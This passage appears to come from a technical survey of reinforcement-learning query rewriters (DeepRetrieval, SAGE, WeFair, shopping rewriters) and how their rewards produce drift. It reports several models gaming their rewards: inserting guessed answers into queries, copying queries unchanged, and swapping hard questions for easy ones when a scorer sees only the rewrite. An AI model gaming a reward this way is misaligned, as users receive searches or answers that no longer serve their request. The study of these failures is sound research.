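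Rewrites could become strangely worded without losing reward. For the FEVER claim that Ron Dennis is unemployed, BM25 returned pages about unemployment when it searched with the original wording. DeepRetrieval rewrote the claim as a quasi-logical statement that Dennis was a person and either employed or unemployed. The rewrite named him four times, which probably gave his name more weight in the search, and his page moved to the top. The rewrite still met the information need, so its odd wording is language drift without query drift.

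A version trained to write queries without reasoning first drifted further. By step 600 it was repeating terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times within a query, yet its final recall for publications was still 51.90%. Wording also varied with the starting model. Qwen and Llama reached similar recall on PubMed, but Qwen's queries were much longer.

### Answers inside queries

When a language model rewrites a question, it may already know the answer, or think it does. Adding the answer to the query can help the search engine find a passage that contains it. Jiang and colleagues call this knowledge injection, and they measured how much it contributed on three question-answering datasets:

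1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each rewrite with the original question and the accepted answers.
2. It flagged answer text that the rewriter could not have derived from the question alone.
3. It removed that text and left the rest of the rewrite unchanged.
4. The researchers searched with both versions and compared the results.

The trained model inserted answers into 22.1% of its queries on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The rate was 41.5% on TriviaQA and 4.6% on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at a passage. An appendix gives higher rates of 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5% without explaining the difference, but the three datasets rank in the same order.

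Removing the inserted answers lowered performance sharply on TriviaQA, so most of the gain there came from the model's existing knowledge. Performance stayed fairly strong without them on Natural Questions, and they made little difference on SQuAD. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inserted answers at relatively high rates on SQuAD without training on this reward, so the behavior doesn't require such training. The trained model's pattern suggests that the reward encourages inserting answers where that raises the score.

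An inserted answer counts as drift mainly when it is wrong. If a user asks who founded a theatre, adding the founder's name to the query helps because it leads to a page that confirms the answer. If the name is wrong, the search engine looks for pages about someone else. A wrong guess can also be harder for the user to notice than an irrelevant result, because the search may return pages that seem to support it.

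An anchored reward penalizes wrong guesses, but guessing can still raise the average reward. Suppose that, without a guess, the first passage containing the answer ranks 30th, which scores 2.0 on DeepRetrieval's scale. A correct guess moves it into the top five, which scores 5.0, and a wrong guess pushes it down to 200th, which scores 0.5. Guessing then raises the average reward whenever the model is right more than a third of the time. At 40% accuracy, the average rises from 2.0 to 2.3, even though results get worse for six users in ten. If the passage already ranks in the top five without a guess, however, the model gains nothing by guessing.

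Labels can also reward the wrong answer. One Natural Questions example asks "who is currently the longest serving supreme court justice", and the only accepted answer is Anthony Kennedy, who retired in 2018. Training on this label favours adding Kennedy's name to the query, although someone asking today wants a different justice. Some TriviaQA answers are also as easy to match by accident as "four" in the violin example, such as "2" for the number of a Star Trek film.

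*Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the generated text doesn't contain the right information. The experiments used expansion without training on a score. Seven language models wrote passages to help verify factual claims, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, also checked whether any sentence in each passage followed from the evidence that annotators had selected. The paper calls a claim matched if at least one sentence did. The table gives Recall@5 when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages.

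| Claims | FEVER, BM25 | SciFact, BM25 | FEVER, Contriever | SciFact, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no expansion | 31.0 | 51.2 | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| All, expanded | 36.4 | 55.1 | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| Matched, expanded | 40.5 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| Unmatched, expanded | 23.8 | 45.9 | 23.4 | 50.8 |

Expansion raised the overall average, but the unmatched claims scored below the average for unexpanded queries. The other models showed the same pattern, with few exceptions. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the language models had seen the evidence during pretraining, which would make expansion look more useful than it is for new or obscure facts. They call this knowledge leakage, though they don't claim to have shown that it caused the gains.

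The comparison probably exaggerates the harm to unmatched claims. The unexpanded scores cover every claim, and the unmatched ones may have been harder to begin with. An unmatched passage may also contain true statements that the annotators didn't select, so it isn't necessarily false. A fairer test would compare scores for the same unmatched claims with and without expansion. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that expansion helps less, and sometimes hurts, when the language model can't answer the query.

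Leakage affects what a trained rewriter learns. If the model knows the answers to many of its training questions, training rewards guessing more often than it would on questions about last week's news. The published insertion rates are averages for whole datasets, so they don't show whether DeepRetrieval guesses mainly when it is likely to be right.

### Copying the user's query

Some rewriters trained this way have learned to leave queries almost unchanged. DeepRetrieval returned the HotpotQA question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" unchanged and scored an NDCG@10 of 0.877. GPT-4o rewrote it to ask for birth dates and a comparison of ages, and scored 0. DeepRetrieval's instructions for several of its neural-retriever tests were to return the original query if no useful expansion was needed.

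Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, found widespread copying of the original query when they reproduced earlier methods, including DeepRetrieval, and described it as reward hacking. They give two causes. The first is that modern retrievers already do well with the original query, so copying it is a safe way to get a high reward, and some earlier prompts encouraged this. The second is that many retrievers were trained on the same benchmarks, which makes them sensitive to phrasing, so even a rewrite that keeps the meaning can lower the score.

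SAGE tries to get the rewriter to explore alternatives. Its prompt offers five strategies, such as expanding a vague query, clarifying which person a name refers to, and turning a claim into a neutral question. The model, Qwen3-4B, has to output a rewrite and the number of the strategy it used. The researchers trained it with GRPO, using NDCG@10 as the reward, minus a fixed penalty whenever the rewrite was identical to the user's query.

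They also tested two ways of adjusting the reward. Strategic Credit Shaping (SCS) ranks the strategies by their average score across the attempts at a query, then divides each rewrite's score by its strategy's rank. Contrastive Reward Shaping (CRS) subtracts a baseline, such as the median score of the attempts.

| Queries | HotpotQA, NDCG@10 | NFCorpus, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6633 | 0.3677 |
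| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 0.6366 | 0.3527 |
| Prompted GPT-4.1 | 0.7118 | 0.3711 |
| DeepRetrieval's method, Qwen3-4B | 0.6681 | 0.3676 |
| SAGE, plain NDCG reward | 0.6894 | 0.3776 |
| SAGE-SCS | 0.6955 | 0.3967 |
| SAGE-CRS | 0.6918 | 0.4035 |

When Qwen3-4B was prompted without training, its rewrites lowered retrieval scores on both HotpotQA and NFCorpus. DeepRetrieval's method brought the scores back to almost exactly those of the original queries, as one would expect from a model that mostly copies them. SAGE-SCS improved on the original queries by 0.032 on HotpotQA and 0.029 on NFCorpus. GPT-4.1 scored even higher on HotpotQA without any training on the reward.

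Some of the smaller differences may be noise. GRPO already subtracts the group's average from every reward, so subtracting the same baseline from every rewrite of a query should not affect training. Yet on NFCorpus, SAGE-CRS scored 0.026 higher than the version with the plain reward. Unless the baseline worked differently in practice, a gap of that size could arise between two runs of essentially the same method.

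SCS changes what training favours. Suppose the best strategy for a query averages 0.6 and the second-best averages 0.5. A rewrite that scores 0.9 with the second-best strategy gets a reward of 0.45, less than an average rewrite with the best strategy. This may help the model learn which strategies work in general, but it can also steer it away from the best rewrite for a particular user.

To test the measures against copying, Wang and colleagues trained SAGE-SCS on HotpotQA in three ways:

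| Training condition | Queries changed | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows the original query | 50.9% | 0.671 |
| Prompt encourages rewriting | 95.1% | 0.694 |
| Prompt encourages rewriting, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 99.8% | 0.692 |

The prompt made most of the difference. Adding the penalty almost eliminated copying but lowered the score slightly, probably because some of the original queries were already as good as any rewrite. Elsewhere, the paper gives the penalty as 0.05. With that penalty, an original query that scores 0.90 receives a reward of 0.85, so training would favor a rewrite that scores 0.86, even though the rewrite serves the user slightly worse. The penalty also applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it with a trivial change.

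Copying the original query does not always seem to be reward hacking. When that query already retrieves the right documents, the reward is correct to favour it, and keeping it is right for the user. But a model that copies from the start may never discover better rewrites for the queries that need them. Nogueira and Cho met a similar problem when their network's probabilities became too concentrated for it to try new words, and they added a term to the training objective to counter this. Copying cannot cause drift, but penalising it can encourage over-rewriting, which WeFair's developers had to address in a rewriter trained on user behaviour.

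SAGE's prompt also tells the model not to insert assumed answers. But it asks it to fill in the missing links in multi-step questions, and gives the example of adding Elon Musk's name to a question about where the head of SpaceX was born. If the model gets such a link wrong, the search is about the wrong person. NDCG drops if this lowers the relevant documents in the ranking, but it doesn't measure whether the model followed the instruction against assumed answers.

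### Broader rewards and explicit checks

Later systems have changed the reward in ways that could reduce drift. *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (2025) uses GRPO to train a rewriter that works from retrieved documents, with the reward

NDCG@10 + w × Recall@100,

where w sets the importance of recall. This could reduce the narrowing seen earlier on TREC web topics, where adding keywords raised NDCG@10 but lowered Recall@100. For the topics with four or more subtopics, the combined reward would favour the original queries once w exceeded about 0.65.

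*QREF* (2026) trains a model to refine the queries that an AI research agent writes. Its reward is based on which of the entities needed for the current step, such as people or places, appear in the results of the refined queries compared with the results of the agent's own. Losing an entity that the agent's query had found therefore counts differently from failing to find one that the agent's query had also missed. Because the comparison is with the agent's query, the reward would not detect drift between the person's request and that query.

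A reward in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes an explicit check on the rewrite:

reward = g × faithfulness × form.

The factor g is high when passages containing the answer rank near the top, and the other two factors reduce the reward for unfaithful or malformed rewrites. A rewrite with g = 0.9 but a faithfulness of 0.2 receives a reward of 0.18, while a faithful rewrite with g = 0.5 receives 0.5. Penalizing unfaithful rewrites addresses the weakness of matching answer strings. The program computes all three factors without a language model, so the faithfulness check is predictable and takes little compute, but it is limited in how well it captures meaning. It could score a helpful rewrite as unfaithful if the rewrite shares few words with the original query.

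### How much the absence of drift counts

The problems documented in the DeepRetrieval and SAGE experiments are inserted answers and copying. Neither paper reports that training made rewrites drift from users' needs, and the scores make some kinds of drift unlikely. For example, DeepRetrieval could not have found 65% of the studies that reviewers cited if it had often switched to unrelated topics.

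Neither these researchers nor Nogueira and Cho had people judge the rewrites against the information need, before or after training. The check for inserted answers compares a rewrite with the accepted answers, and SAGE's modification rate records only whether the text changed. Neither measure would detect that a rewrite had dropped part of a request or chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, so the lack of reported drift is weak evidence that none occurred.

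Better scores on new queries don't rule out drift, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. If reviews cite mostly randomized trials, restricting searches to such trials will look like an improvement in both training and testing. The benchmarks also contain few queries as incomplete as "crepe cake". HotpotQA questions are mostly full sentences that name their subjects, so a rewriter is less likely to choose the wrong reading.

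An average can also hide a small group of badly served users. SAGE-SCS's gain of 0.032 on HotpotQA is equally consistent with small improvements on every query and with 95% of queries improving by 0.06 while the other 5% drifted and lost 0.5 each. Publishing the change in score for each query would help show which happened and let people read the rewrites that lost the most.

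## Training experiments with clicks and viewing as the reward

Clicks and viewing times cost a search company almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people who typed the queries. But people also click on famous names and watch whatever entertains them, so a rewriter trained on this behaviour could learn to change what a query is about. The most direct test comes from WeFair, the WeChat video-search rewriter from the crepe cake example. In October 2026, Ren and colleagues compared it with other rewriters and counted how often each one drifted. They also trained one starting model with several rewards, including one for viewing.

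### How WeFair learned from search logs

Ren and colleagues searched four weeks of logs for people who typed a query, clicked nothing, typed another query and then watched one of the resulting videos for more than ten seconds. The second query suggests what the first one left out. Many of these pairs are two separate requests, so the researchers used rules to remove about half of the pairs and had language models vote on the rest. They kept a pair if the second query continued the same request, added something useful and drew on the user's history.

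This left 138,000 reformulations. The developers also collected 461,000 queries that the rewriter should leave unchanged, either because the user had watched a result or because nothing in the history supported the change the user later made. A further 1.5 million examples paired a query with the user's earlier searches and viewing. Training then had three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model first predicts queries from the user's history, then practises explaining its choice of output, and finally gives the output alone.
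2. DPO brings in viewing. The model writes 64 candidates for each query. The preferred output is either the user's own reformulation or a candidate whose top ten results include a relevant video that the user later watched. A rejected candidate has no such video in its top 100. If the query needs no rewrite, the preferred output is the marker for preservation.
3. In GRPO, the model makes 32 attempts at each query. It earns 2 for reproducing the user's reformulation exactly, 0.5 for correctly leaving a query unchanged, and 0 for anything else.

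The reward in the last stage is a very strict anchor, since even a perfect paraphrase of the user's reformulation earns nothing.

### How the judge counted drift

The test set came from the three days after the training data and contained 12,528 queries that needed a rewrite and 7,168 that did not. A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, judged the rewrites. It was given the user's actions before and after the query, including the reformulation the user typed, so it had much better evidence of what the user needed than the rewriter did.

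The judge followed WeFair's narrow definition of drift, under which unsupported additions count as hallucinations, not drift. Ren and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human reviews of 500 responses and found 96.6% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.919.

All 500 responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which seldom drifts. At its measured rate, the sample would have contained only about 13 drifted rewrites, so the check is weak evidence of how well the judge recognises drift or how it treats the clumsier output of small models. Still, only a large bias could produce the differences below.

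The test queries were not a random sample of traffic either. Nearly two thirds needed a rewrite, whereas WeFair rewrites 42% of queries in live use, and the filters kept only reformulations that the user's history could explain. The drift rates are therefore more useful for comparing rewriters than for estimating how often users encounter drift.

### Trained and prompted rewriters compared

Ren and colleagues tested WeFair, two earlier methods (WeWrite and AWHCP), and three general-purpose models given only instructions. They calculated drift as a share of all queries that needed a rewrite, which favours a model that leaves many of those queries unchanged. The fourth column of the table corrects for this by dividing drift by the share of those queries that the model rewrote. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

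| Rewriter | Rewrote, of queries needing it | Drifted, of queries needing a rewrite | Drifted, of those it rewrote | Left alone, of queries needing no rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.7% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | 79.8% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 61.1% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 63.0% |
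| WeWrite-0.8B | 89.3% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 31.0% |
| WeWrite-2B | 95.8% | 16.5% | 17.2% | 10.0% |
| WeWrite-4B | 94.4% | 15.9% | 16.8% | 20.3% |
| AWHCP-2B | 97.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| AWHCP-8B | 94.6% | 13.3% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| WeFair-0.8B | 91.2% | 9.5% | 10.4% | 49.5% |
| WeFair-2B | 94.5% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 53.4% |
| WeFair-4B | 94.1% | 6.0% | 6.4% | 55.2% |

The correction makes little difference. WeWrite-2B drifted in about 17% of its rewrites and Gemini in about 5%. WeFair-2B's rate was only slightly higher than Gemini's, although it rewrote far more of the queries that needed it. Using the broader definition of drift would not close the gap between WeWrite-2B and WeFair-2B. Even if every hallucination also counted as drift, the rates would be at most 22.8% for WeWrite-2B and 7.8% for WeFair-2B, as a share of queries that needed a rewrite.

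The judge did not check for drift when a model rewrote a query it should have left alone, so the drift rates in the table leave out any harm from those rewrites. WeWrite-2B rewrote 90% of such queries. These roughly 6,400 rewrites made up about 35% of its total. WeFair-2B rewrote 47% of the queries it should have left alone.

### What the rival rewriters learned from

Neither rival's reward is based directly on clicks or viewing, so the table does not prove that training on engagement causes drift.

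Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When & How to Write for Personalized Demand-aware Query Rewriting in Video Search*, describe how WeWrite works. Its training data also come from people who gave up on one query and succeeded with the next. Viewing time decides which pairs enter the data, but the reward itself compares the rewrite with the user's actual reformulation, using a measure of word overlap called ROUGE-L. If the overlap exceeds a threshold, the reward becomes

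1 + α × log(search volume + 1),

where search volume is how often people have typed the rewrite before, α sets the size of the bonus, and the developers limit the logarithm to a fixed range. Below the threshold, the reward is the overlap score alone.

The popularity bonus is meant to favour queries that the search engine answers well. It is also a bonus in the sense used in the theory discussion, because it doesn't depend on what this user needs. It may cause drift despite the threshold. Suppose the user's reformulation was "crepe cake videos" and the model writes "crepe cake recipes". Two of the three words match, so the overlap is 0.67, which passes a threshold of 0.6. The recipe query then gets a higher reward than the correct one if more people search for it.

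Cheng and colleagues measured higher accuracy with the popularity bonus than without it. They counted a rewrite as accurate if a weighted mix of three similarity scores, comparing it with the user's reformulation, was above 0.5. Accuracy was 0.535 after supervised training, 0.564 after GRPO without the bonus and 0.583 with it. However, this measure has the same weakness as the reward, because it would also rate "crepe cake recipes" as similar to "crepe cake videos".

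To avoid drift, WeWrite's developers trained it to leave alone queries such as "air fryer", which a rewriter should not adapt to the user's taste in entertainment. In their own live test, WeWrite increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 1.07% and reduced the rate at which people retyped their queries by 2.97%.

AWHCP was designed for online shopping, so Ren and colleagues had to adapt it. In their version, 60% of the reward's weight is on retrieving additional relevant video titles, 30% on a judge's rating of quality and 10% on format. A title counts as relevant if its words resemble the query and the user's history. For the crepe cake user, whose history included recipe tutorials, this reward could favor recipe videos and so encourage the error that the judge counts as drift. The original system used a real product search and expert reviewers, so its drift rate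 might be quite different.

Unfair comparisons often arise when the inventors of one method rebuild its competitors. This is less of a worry for WeWrite, because five of its seven developers also worked on WeFair. Model size is not much of a problem in comparing WeWrite with WeFair either, since WeFair drifted less at every size. It matters more in comparing trained rewriters with prompted ones, because the prompted models were much larger. Ren and colleagues did not report drift rates for the small models before training, so the table cannot show how much of WeWrite's drift came from its reward.

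### One starting model and several rewards

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the reward. Ren and colleagues took a 2-billion-parameter model that had finished supervised training, skipped the DPO stage and ran GRPO with five different rewards, using the same total amount of data. All five paid for exact matches and correct preservation. Four added something else, worth up to 0.5:

- The viewing reward paid 0.5 if a rewrite's top ten results included a relevant video that the user later watched.
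- The similarity reward paid according to how many characters a rewrite shared with the user's reformulation.
- Two rewards used a 4-billion-parameter model that accepted or rejected rewrites with different wording. One asked it once, and the other required it to accept the rewrite four times out of four.

The second and third columns of the table are shares of the queries that needed a rewrite. The third is the share that the model rewrote minus the share it rewrote correctly.

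| Training | Rewrite met the need | Rewrite missed the need | Left alone, of queries needing no rewrite | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 72.67% | 21.58% | 25.45% | 55.48% |
| GRPO, exact matching | 78.93% | 14.35% | 55.37% | 70.35% |
| + viewing | 63.47% | 27.59% | 15.85% | 46.14% |
| + similarity | 65.39% | 29.50% | 13.81% | 46.62% |
| + reward model, one vote | 68.20% | 30.27% | 14.24% | 48.56% |
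| + reward model, four votes | 69.99% | 25.54% | 17.37% | 50.84% |

Adding the viewing reward to exact matching cut overall accuracy from 70.35% to 46.14% and correct preservation from 55.37% to 15.85%. The result was worse than with supervised training alone. (The supervised-only model used the same total amount of data, so it may have had more supervised training than the model from which the others started.)

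Ren and colleagues give no drift rates for this experiment, but the third column is a reasonable clue. In their main comparison, drift and hallucination together equaled 70% to 87% of the rewrites that missed the need, depending on the model. If the proportion was similar here, most of the rise in missed rewrites from 14% to 28% came from drift or hallucination.

The similarity reward and the reward model did about as badly as the engagement rewards, even though both compared the rewrite with what the user really meant. The viewing reward was also loosely anchored to the user's intent, since it depended on videos that this user went on to watch, not on what people in general like to watch. These results fit poorly with the theory's prediction that anchored rewards would reduce drift.

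The relative sizes of the rewards may explain much of the over-rewriting. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to a query needing a rewrite, and a quarter of its rewrites match exactly when one is needed. With exact matching alone, the average reward for rewriting is 0.5 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.25, the same as for leaving the query alone (0.5 × 0.5). If 60% of needed rewrites receive an extra 0.5, whether for viewing or anything else, the average reward for rewriting rises to 0.40. Leaving a query alone is then better only when the model assigns a probability above about 62% to no rewrite being needed. Raising the reward for preservation from 0.5 to 0.8 would restore the balance in this example, but Ren and colleagues did not test such a change.

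Over-rewriting cannot explain why rewrites also got worse for queries that needed them. One possible reason is that the extra rewards were too easy to earn. A search for crepe cake recipes might earn one by returning a single eating video in tenth place. In a sample of 500 queries, the judge checked whether the attempts that training was making more likely were correct. All of them were with exact matching, but only 70% were with the viewing reward. However, the figure was 83% with the similarity reward, which gave almost the same overall accuracy, so easy rewards are at best part of the explanation.

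A model can also exploit an exact-match reward by leaving queries unchanged too often, because this earns small rewards and is much easier than guessing the user's next words. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by limiting the reward for unchanged queries and adjusting the mix of training examples. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in SAGE and instead penalised exact copies, which can make a rewriter change queries too often.

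### Viewing data in preference pairs

Viewing data helped when Ren and colleagues used them in DPO instead of in the final reward. Adding DPO to supervised training raised the share of queries requiring a rewrite for which the model's rewrite met the need from 72.67% to 75.86%, but lowered correct preservation from 25.45% to 22.78%. The benefit was larger after exact matching. The full three-stage model's rewrites met the need for 83.95% of the queries that required one and missed it for 10.56%, compared with 14.35% missed without the DPO stage.

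Some of this gain may not come from the viewing signal, because many of the preferred outputs in DPO were users' own reformulations. The pairs also excluded borderline cases, since the preferred rewrite had a watched video in its top ten results and the rejected one had none in its top 100. Because the pairs came from a fixed set of candidates, the model could not search for new rewrites that exploited the viewing signal, as it can in GRPO. The final stage could then correct any problems the model had learned.

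Preference training on unfiltered clicks has worked less well. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) concerns a related problem at Baidu, the Chinese search company, where a model suggests what a user might ask next. Training the model to prefer clicked suggestions over unclicked ones lowered the click rate in two tasks, which the researchers attribute to noise in people's clicks. Training on predicted click rates raised clicks but narrowed the range of suggestions, because those with high predicted rates tended to resemble each other.

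### WeFair in live use

Ren and colleagues then ran a ten-day test in WeChat, with WeWrite as the control. WeFair-2B produced the following relative changes, all statistically significant:

| System | Click-through rate | Rate of views over 10 seconds | Rate of retyped queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeFair with cached results | +1.954% | +2.281% | −1.628% |
| WeFair with cached results and an added vector search | +2.951% | +2.593% | −2.350% |

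The first row is the fairer test of the rewriter because WeWrite also used cached results. It still doesn't isolate the rewriter's effect, since WeFair's rewrites also influenced the final ranking.

WeFair, a more faithful rewriter, gained viewers, so drifting towards entertaining videos is probably not the best way to increase viewing. A company can therefore reduce drift without losing engagement. However, nobody measured drift in the live test, and people may stop retyping queries because they are satisfied or because they have given up.

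In one live example, a user who had been looking for a particular city's education bureau typed "education account". WeFair added "education bureau" but left out the city. The city bureau's account then disappeared from WeFair's top six, though it had supplied the top two videos in the comparison system.

### Shopping rewriters that trade relevance for reach

Online shops have trained rewriters on a mixture of relevance, clicks and new results. Taobao developers Peng, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted in *Large Language Model based Long-tail Query Rewriting in Taobao Search* that a rewrite can look similar to a query and still retrieve different products. They therefore scored each rewrite by the products it retrieved, including how relevant the products were and how many were new.

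Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Matters*, built a similar reward for JD.com, a large Chinese shop, and tested its parts one at a time. The main part is

relevance × new products + clicked products.

Relevance is a model's estimate of how well the rewrite's products fit the original query. New products are those that the original query did not retrieve, relative to the number that it did. Clicked products are those the rewrite retrieves that users clicked after typing the original query, with more weight for higher positions. Dai and colleagues then multiply the total by

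α × difference from the original wording × (length of the query / length of the rewrite).

An unchanged query therefore receives no reward. The length ratio discourages padding, which the reward in *CoRe* (2026) did not penalise and only separate stability checks caught. But the ratio also rewards leaving words out, because it doubles when a rewrite is half as long.

Multiplying relevance by the proportional increase in products can still favor a less relevant rewrite. A rewrite with a relevance of 0.9 that adds 20% more products scores 0.18, while one with a relevance of 0.5 that doubles the number of products scores 0.50.

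All the GRPO runs in the table started from the same supervised model. Recall measures how many of the clicked products the rewrites could find.

| Reward | Relevance to the original query | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 72.32 | 63.74 |
| Relevance only | 84.15 | 34.07 |
| Clicked products only | 74.17 | 64.04 |
| New products only | 33.97 | 47.22 |
| Relevance × new products + clicked products | 68.98 | 62.39 |
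| The same, multiplied by the wording and length terms | 64.16 | 70.18 |
| Final reward, which also requires a correct relevance label | 69.65 | 67.94 |

This is the clearest before-and-after evidence on rewards of this kind. Rewarding the rewriter only for new products, with no requirement that they relate to the query, halved relevance, while rewarding it only for clicked products raised relevance slightly. The clicks were closely tied to the original query because they came from people who had typed it, so the rewriter could not get more reward by finding something else that people like to click.

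Adding reward terms for different wording and shorter rewrites lowered relevance by almost five points and raised recall by almost eight. The final reward recovered some relevance by requiring the model to label each rewrite correctly as relevant or not. For example, the model labelled "tablet" irrelevant as a rewrite of "Xiaomi pad". In live use, the system discards rewrites labelled irrelevant.

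The final model still scored 2.67 points lower on relevance than the supervised one. The same relevance model supplied part of the reward and the test score, which would normally inflate the trained rewriter's score, so the decline is probably real. However, a drop in average relevance does not measure how often rewrites drift. In a seven-day live test on 10% of traffic, the new rewriter raised click-through by 0.082% and the conversion rate by 0.181% compared with the previous system.

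In *LESER* (Zhang, Mandal and colleagues, 2025), eBay trained a model to add several searches to a user's query, without using clicks in the reward. The reward is the relevance of the combined results divided by that of the original results, plus 0.1 times the same ratio for the number of results. The second ratio has no upper limit, so six times as many results would make up for losing half the relevance. Training still raised the share of queries whose relevance improved, from 8.9% with prompting alone to 32.4% with supervised training and GRPO. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many queries got less relevant results, and they did not measure whether each added search was faithful to the request. In one of their examples, the model adds a search for a particular Logitech trackball to the query "ergonomic mouse". This suits some shoppers but narrows the search for others.

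### Generic rewrites at Dewu

Training on clicks can also favour rewrites that are too broad. *SPEAR* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Dewu, a Chinese shopping app where users post about products. Dewu's system chooses among existing candidate rewrites and trains on whether people click the items retrieved. The older version tended to choose common phrases such as "phone case". For "men's winter pajamas for sleeping", its top ten rewrites included plain "pajamas", "men's clothing" and a down jacket from a sportswear brand.

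Wu and colleagues blame the way the older system combined its confidence in a rewrite with the match between that rewrite and an item. Suppose a generic rewrite has a confidence of 0.9 and a match of 0.2, while a specific one has 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the numbers ranks the generic rewrite higher, by 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them ranks the specific one higher, by 0.21 to 0.18. Wu and colleagues also say that overall click rates hide the problem, because generic rewrites do get clicks.

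Switching to multiplication raised the average similarity between queries and their top ten rewrites from 0.699 to 0.782. The full system, which also uses separate parts of the model to learn from clicks and to learn retrieval, reached 0.826. Wu and colleagues measured similarity with a model trained on human relevance labels, so their scores are a better guide to drift than word overlap, though the measure would still give low scores to some rewrites that helpfully depart from the query.

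Adding just a new selector, trained only on clicks, to the old system raised the share of clicked items retrieved in the top-ten test from 0.169 to 0.317, while similarity fell only from 0.699 to 0.695. This suggests that better use of clicks need not cause much further drift. However, the old system had already learned from clicks, so the comparison does not show how faithful its choices would have been without them.

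App users saw much smaller changes. Annotators compared the old and new systems on 150 queries where their results differed, and the rate of badly irrelevant results fell by 0.46 percentage points. In the live test, click-through rose by 0.259% and reading depth by 0.733%.

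## Training experiments with the quality of the response as the reward

When a model writes an answer or draws a picture from a rewrite, developers can score that response directly. Some compare it with a known correct answer. Others have a second model judge its quality, in which case the reward depends on whether the judge receives the user's original prompt, the rewrite, both or neither.

### One contract question and three scorers

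Suppose a user pastes a clause from an employment contract into a chatbot and asks, "Is this contract clause enforceable in Ohio?" During training, the rewriter tries both "Would an Ohio court enforce the clause below, and why?" and "What makes a contract clause enforceable?" The chatbot's answer to the first is specific but hedged, because the outcome depends on facts the user left out. Its answer to the second is a clear overview of contract law that never mentions the user's clause.

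The scores in this table are invented. The last column assumes that the rewriter produced the general question 10% of the time before training and that training reaches the optimum for a KL penalty with β = 0.1.

| What the scorer receives | Ohio answer | General answer | General question after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question and answer | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2% |
| Rewrite and answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 45% |
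| Answer only | 0.6 | 0.7 | 23% |

A scorer that receives only the rewrite gives the general answer a higher score because it is an excellent reply to the rewritten question. The scorer's input does not include the fact that the user asked about Ohio. The rewriter can therefore get a higher reward by replacing hard questions with easy ones, even if the scorer makes no mistakes.

Giving the scorer the original question ties the reward to what the user asked, but the scores can still be wrong. A scorer with little knowledge of Ohio law might mark down the hesitant answer and overrate a polished overview that mentions Ohio once.

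### Correct answers and strange questions

An early experiment, *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017), needed no judge because it used questions with known answers. It trained a rewriter that sits between a user and a question-answering model. The questions were Jeopardy! clues with the common function words removed. The reward was F1, which measures the word overlap between the returned answer and the correct one. The reward is anchored to the original clue because it is computed against that clue's correct answer.

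Before reinforcement learning, the rewriter was a paraphraser trained on translations and pairs of similar questions. Its best single rewrite scored 31.0 F1 on the test set, below the 34.6 scored with the original clues. After reinforcement learning, the best single rewrite scored 36.8. The full system, which tried 20 rewrites and chose among the answers, reached 45.6. Most of its gain over the original clues came from having 20 answers to choose from, because the paraphraser had already reached 42.9 in the same way.

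The trained rewriter's questions were barely English. In a follow-up, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent*, found that 99.8% of them began with "What is name", perhaps because almost all the answers were names of some kind. The average length rose from 6.3 words to 11.9, partly through repetition. These examples come from their analysis:

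| Clue as the rewriter received it | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace | Who influenced count wrote war? | What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace? |
| cleveland peninsula 40 miles northwest ketchikan state | The cleveland peninsula 40 miles? | What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state? |

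In the Gandhi example, the fluent paraphrase had dropped both Gandhi and peace, and the trained rewriter put them back. The resulting question is harder to read but closer in meaning to the clue. Training made another rewrite both harder to read and further from the clue's meaning. The answer to that clue was the high mountain range that formed when India ran into Eurasia. The paraphraser had kept the request for a mountain range, but the trained rewriter wrote "What is name were tertiary period in india plowed eurasia?", which keeps only the geological background.

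Unreadable wording and a changed topic are therefore separate problems, and an anchored reward can reduce one while increasing the other. Buck and colleagues showed that the odd wording came from the reward training, since the starting model could write fluent questions from the same clues. Sullivan and Koller describe a similar language drift in reasoning. Buck and colleagues did not count how often training restored or removed part of a request.

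The task also let some drift go largely unpenalized. The question-answering model looked for its answer in web snippets that Google had returned for the clue, and these stayed the same whatever the rewrite said, so a rewrite that lost the request could still lead to the right answer. Buck and colleagues warn that a rewriter can learn to send the same meaningless question for every clue and still earn a fair reward, because the answering model has a strong prior for what an answer looks like. They usually prevented this by adding a term to the training objective that favours variety. The rewriter could also learn to make only minimal changes, much like the copying that SAGE's developers found in search.

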